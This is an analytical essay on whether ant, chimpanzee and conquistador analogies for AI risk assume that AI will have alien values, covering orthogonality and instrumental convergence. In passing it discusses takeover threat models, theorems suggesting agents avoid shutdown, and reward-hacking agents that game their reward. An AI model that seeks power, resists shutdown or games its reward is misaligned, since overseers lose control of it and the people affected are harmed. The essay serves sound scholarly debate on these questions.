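# Do historical analogies for AI risk assume that AI will have alien values?

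## The analogies and what they are used to show

People who warn that advanced AI could harm humanity often reason from cases in which a stronger party met a weaker one. The usual examples are humans and ants, humans and gorillas or chimpanzees, and the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. The weaker side fared badly in each case, and the writers infer that humans could fare similarly alongside much more capable machines. The known case, such as humans and chimpanzees, is called the source case, and the unknown case, AI and humans, is called the target case.

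These stories combine a capability gap with value divergence. A capability gap is a large difference between two parties in their power to get what they want, like that between a person with a bulldozer and a colony of ants. Value divergence means that the stronger party's aims give little or no weight to the weaker party's interests, for whatever reason, as when the driver never looks for anthills before starting the engine. A capability gap can exist without value divergence. A parent is far more capable than a newborn but usually cares about its interests. It therefore matters which feature a writer uses a historical case to show, and the best-known authors differ on this more than their similar imagery suggests.

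### Cases offered as evidence about power

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, wrote the most detailed treatment of the conquests. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, retells three campaigns of the early sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and beat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. After a revolt drove him out of the capital, he returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies.
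- Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague, and seized the emperor at a meeting to which he had come promising peace.
- Afonso, a Portuguese commander, took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with a thousand or so European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo's lesson, which concerns only the means of conquest, is that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a minuscule share of the world's resources, has only somewhat better technology and cunning, knows little about the place it is invading and quarrels within its own ranks. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave that June, argued against the view that an AI would need "god-like" intelligence or technology to overcome everyone else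 because it would start out in a laboratory with very little money. The conquistadors' guns took two minutes to reload, and many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. He says they won by using each victory to gain more allies for the next battle.

Readers objected that disease was a major reason for the conquests. Kokotajlo first added a caveat about times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. This dispute is about how the Spaniards succeeded. Kokotajlo calls the conquerors successful only in the sense that they achieved their goals, which he takes as given. He also rightly warns that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

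The Aztecs appear again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI (AI that greatly surpasses humans) would kill everyone. In *The end is nigh*, a hostile review for the *Spectator*, Ball (2025) describes a passage in which the Aztecs confidently await the Spanish invaders, unaware that guns exist. The moral is that an advanced AI might have ways of killing people that nobody yet understands. The book uses a separate six-page parable, about alien birds that keep stones in their nests, to show that an AI might have different values. A later chapter, "We'd Lose", is again about what an AI could do. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, its online companion page, the chapter covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, and whether it would need a long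 time to gain a decisive technological lead. Ball complains that Yudkowsky and Soares skip over why people would necessarily be killed. The Aztec analogy does not answer that complaint, because it concerns an AI's capabilities rather than its motives.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers an analogy with gorillas. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he recalls that around ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. He says gorillas now have essentially no future "beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. This problem is about control and would remain even if the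 machines were kind, since even well-treated gorillas depend on what humans allow.

Russell uses chimpanzees the same way in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from the book. He is answering the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and that this has not helped them much. He gives a separate reason for expecting machines to pursue the wrong things, which is that designers give a machine a fixed objective and cannot write that objective down completely and correctly. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) also keeps the two points separate. It defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others, which leaves open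 what those objectives are.

Critics have also disputed the inference from intelligence to power. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, responds to the chimpanzee comparison Yudkowsky made in a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. In that comparison, humans are somewhat like chimpanzees but smarter, and they control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. The post objects that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees do not dominate the lions and leopards that share their range, and are fairly often killed by them. Humans may have crossed a threshold that other animals did not, and it is an open question whether AI would cross a comparable one. Several people replied that the threshold was the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. One quoted the writer David Chapman, who points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees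 for hundreds of thousands of years. These are good objections to the step from intelligence to a capability gap, but they do not address what an AI would do with such an advantage.

### Cases in which the stronger party does not care

Stephen Hawking popularized the ant analogy in a Reddit question-and-answer session, republished in Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher had asked how to talk to students who picture AI risk as an evil robot from the *Terminator* films. Hawking answered that the real risk is competence, not malice. A superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble "if those goals aren't aligned with ours". He asked the reader to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The ants drown even though the person in charge doesn't hate them.

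The anthill analogy includes both a capability gap and a divergence in values, but Hawking stated the divergence as a condition. The analogy is a good illustration of how a powerful agent can harm others without hating them if its goals leave them out. It gives no reason to think that an AI's goals will leave people out.

Hawking came closer to such a reason when he answered a biologist in the same session without using the ant analogy. He wrote that an AI designed by people, unlike a creature that evolved, can in principle have any drives or goals. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. (A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as health for someone who wants money only to buy medicine.) Hawking added, following the AI researcher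 Steve Omohundro, that a very intelligent AI would probably seek survival and resources as steps towards whatever else it wanted, which could cause problems for the humans who lost those resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to how people treat other species. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a lay reader's account of their book, explains that humans aren't generally murderous towards other creatures, but pursue their own goals and disregard the creatures' goals. A superintelligence would do the same, because training by gradient descent (adjusting a model's internal numbers little by little until its outputs improve) would leave it with inscrutable and alien goals. The argument depends on this claim about training. The comparison with other species mostly makes the claim more vivid, and doesn't support the conclusion if the claim is wrong.

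A comment under the same review makes the argument without the claim about training. The commenter says that when an extremely powerful entity and a mostly powerless one want the same resources, the powerless one is likely to fare badly, as has always been the case in biology, colonialism and politics. Chimpanzees, for example, live at the margins, near extinction, and survive on occasional human good will. Even if some AIs liked people, the commenter adds, they might be too busy competing with other AIs to help. Here, history is meant to support the whole argument, including the claim that good will is scarce.

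A long catalogue of precedents that appeared online in January 2026 contains both uses. It lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical parallels for them. Under unequal power, it lists Cortés and Pizarro again, along with the Norman conquest of England, the East India Company, rabbits in Australia, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Most of these entries concern how a small or unfamiliar force gains control. A few also concern values. British settlers in Australia treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible, and the author infers that an AI could lock in its own goals while human interests became politically irrelevant. Another entry compares the European states that carved up Africa, with little regard for the people living there, to a misaligned superintelligence. By calling the superintelligence misaligned, the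 author assumes that its values differ from human ones.

The catalogue also contains a general argument that human preferences would stop mattering because people could no longer enforce them. But parties sometimes honour preferences that nobody can enforce, such as those of a newborn.

### How an argument from analogy works

In the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, cognitive scientist Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. People need not be like ants for the anthill to be a fair comparison, but the two parties must be related in the same way in both cases.

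An analogical *argument* goes further. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out, the source resembles the target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. Known differences count against it, if they are relevant. Here is the chimpanzee case in that form:

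| | Source case: humans and chimpanzees | Target case: AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees | AI is more intelligent than humans (by assumption) |
| Difference | Chimpanzees did not design or teach humans | Humans build AI and train it, largely on human writing |
| Carried over: power | Humans control what happens to chimpanzees | AI would control what happens to humans |
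| Carried over: values | Human aims give chimpanzees little weight | AI's aims would give humans little weight |

Counting similarities is a poor test of such an argument. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, the relation "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too. The similarity has to be relevant to the feature that someone wants to infer. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, required that the known similarities be causally related to that feature in the source case, and that no essential property or causal relation of the source be known to be missing from the target.

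The row about power does fairly well by Hesse's standard. Human intelligence, and the knowledge people accumulate with it, plausibly caused human dominance over other apes. The row about values does worse. An engineer's intelligence explains how she can flood a valley but not why she doesn't care about the ants in it, since being less intelligent would hardly make her care. Her indifference has some other cause, presumably in how humans came to care about the things they do, and the comparison supports a conclusion about AI's values only if there is reason to think that something similar is at work in AI.

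The encyclopedia notes that Hesse's causal condition may be too strict, because a strong correlation is sometimes enough. Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared a dozen other properties with the electricity in his laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points. Someone could likewise argue that powerful parties have neglected weak ones so regularly that the pattern deserves trust, whatever its cause. But a fair sample would have to include cases such as parents and infants, or people and their dogs, which are left out of warnings about AI.

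Aristotle's account of argument from example raises the same difficulty. To show that it would be bad for Athens to fight its neighbour Thebes, he cites the Thebans' war against their own neighbours, the Phocians, which turned out badly for the Thebans. The inference depends on the general claim that fighting one's neighbours is bad. We can read that claim as something learned from the example or as something the speaker already assumed. The anthill and conquest analogies also need a general claim, something like "much more capable parties disregard less capable ones", which we can read in the same two ways.

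Today's leading AI systems are built from language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by humans. Given "the capital of France is", for example, it learns to expect "Paris". Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding an answer that admits ignorance over one that bluffs. Chimpanzees did neither to humans. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has proposed a variant of the ant comparison that is closer to this situation, in which we suppose that ants had somehow been in a position to align humans with the ants' interests. His own concern is that humans have options for which ants have no concepts, but his ants, unlike Hawking's, help shape the stronger party.

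Values can also diverge in more than one way. An agent might have alien values, meaning final goals of a kind that humans do not have, such as wanting only to know as many digits of pi as possible. Or it might show partiality, caring about the same kinds of things as the other party but for itself or its own group. Two heirs who each want the family house, for example, are in conflict because they want the same thing. If the conquerors of Mexico and Peru were more like the heirs, their conduct could be excellent evidence that strong parties disregard weak ones without being evidence for alien values.

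Even a single case gives some support to the comparison with power. Beyond that, the question is whether the source cases give good reason to expect AI's values to diverge from ours, or whether the people who draw the comparison add that assumption themselves.

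## Where the premise about values enters the argument

The warning is easier to examine with its premises written out:

1. The capability premise: AI will be far more capable than humans.
2. The values premise: AI's aims will give little or no weight to human interests.
3. The harm premise: a far more capable party with such aims harms the weaker party.

If all three are true, AI will harm humans.

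The historical cases support the harm premise. The Spaniards in Mexico, the engineer at the anthill and the people who clear chimpanzee forests all had far more power than the other party, gave its interests little weight and left it worse off. The cases would also support the values premise if AI shared whatever made the stronger parties disregard the weaker ones. Suppose people ignore ants because natural selection gave people strong feelings about relatives and about others who could return a favour, and ants are neither. The anthill case is then evidence about AI only if training gives AI similar attachments that exclude people. Training might do this, but the reason to think so would have to come from facts about training, and the anthill case would add little to those facts.

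### Two versions of the "second species" argument

Some writers leave out the premise that AI will have alien values. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents the "second species" argument, which he considers the most succinct argument for AI risk. It reaches the conclusion "That's scary" from a single premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans.

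Carlsmith calls this argument "very far from airtight logic" and uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. He is right about the logic, because a second species that was more powerful than humans but devoted to them would be much less scary. Anyone who finds the argument persuasive has therefore assumed something about what the second species wants, probably from how humans treat other animals. When he has more time, Carlsmith adds that people won't be able to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals end up conflicting with human interests. That is close to the harm premise, and it leaves the conflict of goals as a condition, as Hawking did with the anthill. He also mentions that the comparison with arriving aliens is weakened by the fact that people get to build the AIs.

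Carlsmith's longer work, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), fills this gap with an argument from six premises, which the philosopher David Thorstad sets out in his critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The first two are that, by 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned agents, roughly those with the goals people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over humans, that this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. The assumption about values is in the third premise. That premise is a claim about engineering that doesn't rely on analogies with apes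 or conquerors, and progress in engineering could show it to be wrong.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, starts from the second species argument too. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, expands it into four claims. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he thinks there is a significant chance that:

- people will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans;
- those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals;
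- their goals will be misaligned with ours, meaning that they aim at outcomes we would find undesirable and that trade off against what we want;
- the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo argues for misalignment separately from the analogy with what humans did to other species. He says that human desires are complex and nuanced and that existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

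Ngo also ranks the claims by his confidence in each, assuming the earlier claims in the argument are true. He is most confident that people will build such AIs, then that misaligned ones would take control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals. The historical cases therefore mainly support the claim about taking control, which he already found fairly easy to believe, and add little support for the two he doubted more. Ngo worries that his arguments about goals rely too much on anthropomorphism. He writes that humans succeeded not just because of their intelligence but also because of their relentless drive to survive and thrive. Calling AI a second species implies that it has this drive as well as the intelligence.

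The values premise also has to be strong enough to make misaligned AI dangerous. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, as Thorstad points out, but nobody should fear it. He suggests two stronger meanings. An AI might regard the disempowerment of humanity as much less bad than it should, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the standard argument with a values premise of about the required strength: the outcomes AI systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Grace then questions this premise, arguing that people's values differ even after reflection, so an AI whose training went slightly wrong could still have values within the human range. An AI's goals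 will almost certainly differ somewhat from ours, but a writer who argues only for that and then relies on the harm premise is using "misaligned" in two different senses.

### Whether the analogies assume what they are meant to show

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the disputed point. Here, the disputed point is that AI's values will diverge from ours. Whether a comparison with ants or Aztecs begs the question depends on what the speaker uses it to show.

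Often the speaker wants to illustrate a conditional claim, that if AI's aims leave humans out, AI will treat humans as humans treat ants. This isn't circular, because the speaker hasn't asserted that AI's aims will leave humans out, but it also gives the listener no reason to think they will. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, accepts that analogies can explain a new concept or put a picture in someone's head, but thinks that those used in this way are generally bad arguments. He suspects that the pictures give listeners a detailed and false idea of how AI will behave, which the speaker may not intend. If so, an honest illustration can still lead people to accept the premise about values without hearing a reason for it.

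A speaker might go further and offer the cases as inductive evidence for the values premise, arguing that powerful parties have usually neglected weak ones, so AI probably will too. This argument is not circular in form, because someone who doubted the conclusion could still accept the historical facts. It becomes circular if the speaker chose the cases because they contain disregard. Barnett recommends searching for all the relevant examples in the reference class (the set of comparable cases used to estimate how often something happens), without favouring those that fit a desired conclusion.

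Corporations are an awkward member of that class. They do things far beyond any individual's ability, they seek power, and their goals clearly differ from human goals. Grace rewrites the case for AI catastrophe with corporations in place of AI and observes that people do not generally consider corporations an existential danger. Their goals overlap with ours enough that many people broadly favour their existence. One could answer that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. Grace replies that the argument about AI then has to mention these differences. That seems right, and it tends to apply to the inductive argument in general. After a few counterexamples, people have to ask why each stronger party did or did not care, and the number of cases matters much less.

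A story in Russell's *Human Compatible* supports a more modest conclusion. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, a superior alien civilization e-mails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receives an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. The aliens' intentions aren't part of the story. Ngo uses a version of it to separate how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously to take it. Even if people doubted that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, they should expect the arrival to be a huge event and work hard to make it go well.

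This case for caution does not beg the question, because it requires only a realistic chance that AI's values will diverge from ours. The story cannot show that such a chance exists. Ngo also warns against pushing the argument too far, for example by claiming that AI safety work should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1%. He says that most researchers in the field put the chance much higher, and that a figure that low would probably mean the arguments contained some fundamental confusion.

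Someone could also treat the cases as proof that AI will disregard humans. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith both disclaim this use, which begs the question. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a forum post, explains that an argument by analogy needs two cases that are similar in the relevant ways. Here the relevant similarity would be whatever made the engineer at the anthill indifferent, so anyone who asserts without argument that AI shares it has assumed the premise about values. The only other way to prove the conclusion is a universal law that far more capable parties always disregard weaker ones, and parents who care for their infants are a counterexample.

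### Replacing the chimpanzee with a dog

A speaker can also build in an assumption about AI's values by choosing a particular animal for an analogy, perhaps without noticing. Barnett quotes a podcast interview in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. In this comparison, the animal may be cute, but it is fundamentally alien, and however well you raise it, it could "tear off your face when it's an adult". The chimpanzee stands for the AI here, although it stands for humanity in the second species argument. Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid.

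Chimpanzees and retrievers both belong to another species, can grow up in a human home and have minds that we can't read, but the retriever is reliably fond of people. Replacing the chimpanzee with a retriever therefore changes the premise about values and keeps most of the comparison the same. A chimpanzee is also stronger, but using a mastiff instead would address that difference. The comparison no longer works as a warning when the animal is a dog, so the alarming part must have been the chimpanzee's assumed disposition, since a strange mind and a human upbringing were not enough to cause alarm.

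Barnett agrees that the chimpanzee analogy shows that misalignment is logically possible, but he sees no reason to prefer it to the retriever analogy as a guide to what is plausible. Chris Leong, who commented on the post, defended the chimpanzee analogy as a reminder that appearances can deceive, for people who expect an AI to become moral if we treat it like a well-brought-up child. Barnett agreed that appearances can deceive but said he knew of no particularly strong reasons to think they do in this case.

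A defender of the chimpanzee analogy could add that dogs are unusual, since people have domesticated only a tiny share of all species and it took many generations. But nobody bred chimpanzees to be good company, while developers select AI systems for helpful behaviour. That makes training look more like dog breeding than like adopting a wild animal. These arguments are better than simply citing one animal or the other, because they concern how the creature came to have its disposition.

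Barnett wants people to rely much less on analogies and to make detailed arguments about AI itself. He also sketches what he expects, which is AI that develops within human society. David Manheim objected in a comment that this sketch is not a real alternative to analogy. Barnett describes it as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", but Manheim found no detailed model or concrete prediction behind it and called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". He argued that an open analogy at least makes it clear what the argument is. This is a fair criticism of the sketch, which Barnett himself labels a picture and not an argument, but it doesn't make the chimpanzee analogy any stronger. If both sides are relying on intuition about what AI will want, neither has given much reason for confidence.

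### How much each premise changes the total risk

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters which premise the analogies support. Suppose the chance of value divergence is 0.3. If there is no divergence, AI still has a 0.05 chance of harming humanity, through an accident, say. Write *h* for the chance of harm if there is divergence. The total chance of harm is then

0.3 × *h* + 0.7 × 0.05.

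If a reader raises *h* from 0.5 to 0.9 after learning how few men Cortés needed, the reader's total rises from 0.185 to 0.305. With *h* held at 0.9, the total is about 0.09 if the chance of divergence is 0.05, and about 0.82 if that chance is 0.9.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the chance of divergence varied over a wider range than *h* did. But the result is similar when both change by the same amount. Starting from a 0.3 chance of divergence and an *h* of 0.9, raising the chance of divergence by 0.1 adds 0.085 to the total, while raising *h* by 0.1 adds only 0.03.

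The effect of the conquest stories also depends on what the listener already believed:

| Chance of divergence | Total if *h* is 0.5 | Total if *h* is 0.9 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.455 | 0.815 | 0.36 |

Cortés gives people who think divergence very likely good reason to be alarmed, but someone who thinks it unlikely can accept the whole story and barely change their estimate. This may be part of why the same example seems decisive to some people and irrelevant to others. The sceptic in the top row still has some reason for caution, because with *h* at 0.9 there is a 0.045 chance that AI's values diverge *and* AI does harm, which is a lot if the harm is extinction.

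### Whether indifference leads to harm

Critics also dispute the harm premise. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats and presumably don't care about them, but Grace writes that elephants "have not in any sense won over gnats". Grace uses the example to question whether intelligence brings control. It also suggests that indifference does little damage when two parties have nothing to compete over. The engineer drowns the ants because she wants their valley, and she leaves millions of other anthills alone. Defenders of the harm premise therefore need a reason to think that an AI would want what people need.

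The usual reason is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Hawking's remark about survival and resources relied on this thesis. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, the two people are probably at odds.

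*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis for real-world intelligence altogether, on the grounds of the frame problem, roughly the difficulty of computing which of countless facts matter to a decision. Thorstad's paper, from June 2026, makes a narrower claim, that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish it in the strength that the argument for catastrophe requires. Thorstad separates three claims:

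- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad shows that several well-known statements of the thesis amount only to Goal Realization. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

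The bank example does less damage to the harm premise than it seems to. Thorstad stays out of the bank because he cares about other people, and the harm premise is about a party that doesn't. Much of his case against the informal defences also depends on what AI would value. He accepts that training goes wrong in small ways. One simulated agent, rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and ignored the chests they were meant to open. He doubts that such errors will become catastrophic in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize the plan as terrible, but an intelligent agent that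 didn't care about people could do that too. In any case, the refusal bears on the values premise, because it is a reason to doubt that AI would be so badly misaligned.

Grace's doubts do apply to an agent that cares nothing for people. Taking over the universe would help with almost any goal if it took no effort, but it is extremely hard, and for nearly every human goal, such as finding romance, it isn't worth considering. It would presumably be easier for an AI, but Grace asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes obviously the best one, and says that only evidence about how hard it would actually be could settle this. The agent's time horizon matters too. In Grace's example, someone who mainly wants to win a chess game against the clock has no reason to stop to build up resources for playing better chess. An AI with short-term or easily satisfied goals might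 leave people alone even if it didn't care about them at all.

The mathematical defence of instrumental convergence that Thorstad examines is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and E averages over the reward schemes the agent might have. Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states. They prove that if state A offers every option that state B does, and perhaps more, then at least as many shufflings give A more power than B as give B more power than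 A. An agent that has shut down has only one option, to stay shut down. They conclude that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that they will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad replies that the theorems are about shutdown, and that the step from there to accumulating resources is made with little argument. "Power" in the formula means only the ability to get whatever the agent wants, so an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. He also describes a way to undermine the argument from counting options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around for ever, counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would go in. If they really would, the danger has an easy remedy. If they wouldn't,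 because an intelligent agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, then the number of options is a poor guide to what agents do and gives little reason to expect them to resist shutdown.

Thorstad's final objection is to shuffling an agent's values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. An agent's behavior under shuffled values matters only if its training could easily have produced those values, and Turner and colleagues do not model training. This is a strong objection to the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad adds that a superintelligent AI would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. An AI could reach that conclusion and still not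 act on it, unless its training had also made it care which option is better.

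## What the orthogonality thesis says and what the analogies need

The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that knows which of two outcomes is better but doesn't care. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be paired with more or less any final goal.

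The orthogonality thesis can be pictured as a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Each point represents a logically possible agent. The graph includes both a brilliant agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach and a brilliant agent that wants people to flourish.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out how to get what one wants). An agent can have a great deal of this skill without being wise or good. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, and the thesis is only about skills like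 planning.

A natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and be moved to act on it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, an AI could know that killing is wrong and remain unmoved. Bostrom uses Hume's view as support, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Its mind might also be so unlike ours that it contains nothing we would recognize as a belief or a desire.

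The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a mind that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans. The thesis therefore leaves open how often engineers who try to build a kind AI would succeed.

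In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, and he sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He then argues that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal. One of his better arguments involves an oracle, a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The AI asks the oracle what each available action would lead to and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. Together, the two make a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why its answers would stop being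 useful to someone who wanted paperclips.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference entry, makes a similar argument. If aliens offered you a fortune to produce some outcome, such as more paperclips, and you could work out how, then an agent that wanted that outcome for its own sake could be at least as good at producing it, because the planning is the same whatever the motive. Both arguments are persuasive, but they are about which agents could exist, not how likely people are to build them.

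### Three claims that share a name

People use the word "orthogonality" for at least three different claims:

| Claim | What it holds | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A very intelligent AI could have goals that are bad for people | A coherent description of such an agent |
| Likelihood | There is a substantial chance that the AI people actually build will have such goals | Facts about how developers build and train AI |
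| Independence | An AI's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals | A comparison of goals among AIs of different intelligence |

Critics have charged that people who worry about AI defend possibility when challenged, then draw conclusions that need likelihood or independence. The thesis's name makes these claims easier to confuse, because many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Some of the wording in the original papers adds to the confusion. Armstrong moves from the claim that intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal to the claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He probably means that few combinations are impossible, but a reader could easily conclude that all goals are about equally common among intelligent agents. Bostrom writes that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand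 grains, than one with human-like values. The thesis doesn't imply this claim about likelihood, so it needs its own defence.

The independence claim is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose every AI ever built, whatever its intelligence, wanted people to flourish. Knowing how intelligent an AI was wouldn't help us predict its goals, as the independence claim requires, and none of these AIs would want to harm us. People sometimes combine the claim with the idea that friendly goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, and infer that AI will almost certainly not have them. That inference needs a further assumption about which goals AIs tend to get.

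In practice, Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from a specific team using specific methods, which will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. He says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly concludes that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, then before deploying a new AI we shouldn't be *extremely* confident that it won't, which is a much weaker claim than that we should expect it to.

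### Default divergence

The warnings in the historical analogies depend on a version of the likelihood claim, here called default divergence, which holds that AI built by present methods will probably have values that diverge from human values. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that these methods will produce AI with alien preferences, and that the AI will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response to their book, objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution. Whether or not this objection is fair, default divergence is a claim about what training produces, so findings about training could show it to be false. Those findings could not refute the orthogonality thesis, because even if every laboratory built a kind AI, an unkind one would still be logically possible.

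The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence that cares about people as well as one that doesn't. So if someone argues that AI will treat us as we treat ants, a listener can accept the thesis and still answer that AI might care about people.

The thesis is hard to combine with the analogies. If an agent's intelligence is a poor guide to its goals, we can't infer much about what a different kind of intelligent agent will want from the fact that humans flood anthills. The inference is even weaker if human minds form a tight cluster among possible minds, as Bostrom believes. Someone who relies on the thesis therefore can't also offer human behaviour as evidence that intelligence leads to disregard.

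If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can't infer that a superintelligent AI will be kind just from its intelligence. Some people make this inference because they expect the AI to be clever enough to understand ethics, and Armstrong cites philosophers who have argued that every rational agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others. Someone who is 99% confident in AI's kindness for this reason alone would have to look instead at who is building the AI and how. They might still end up 99% confident, or only 10%.

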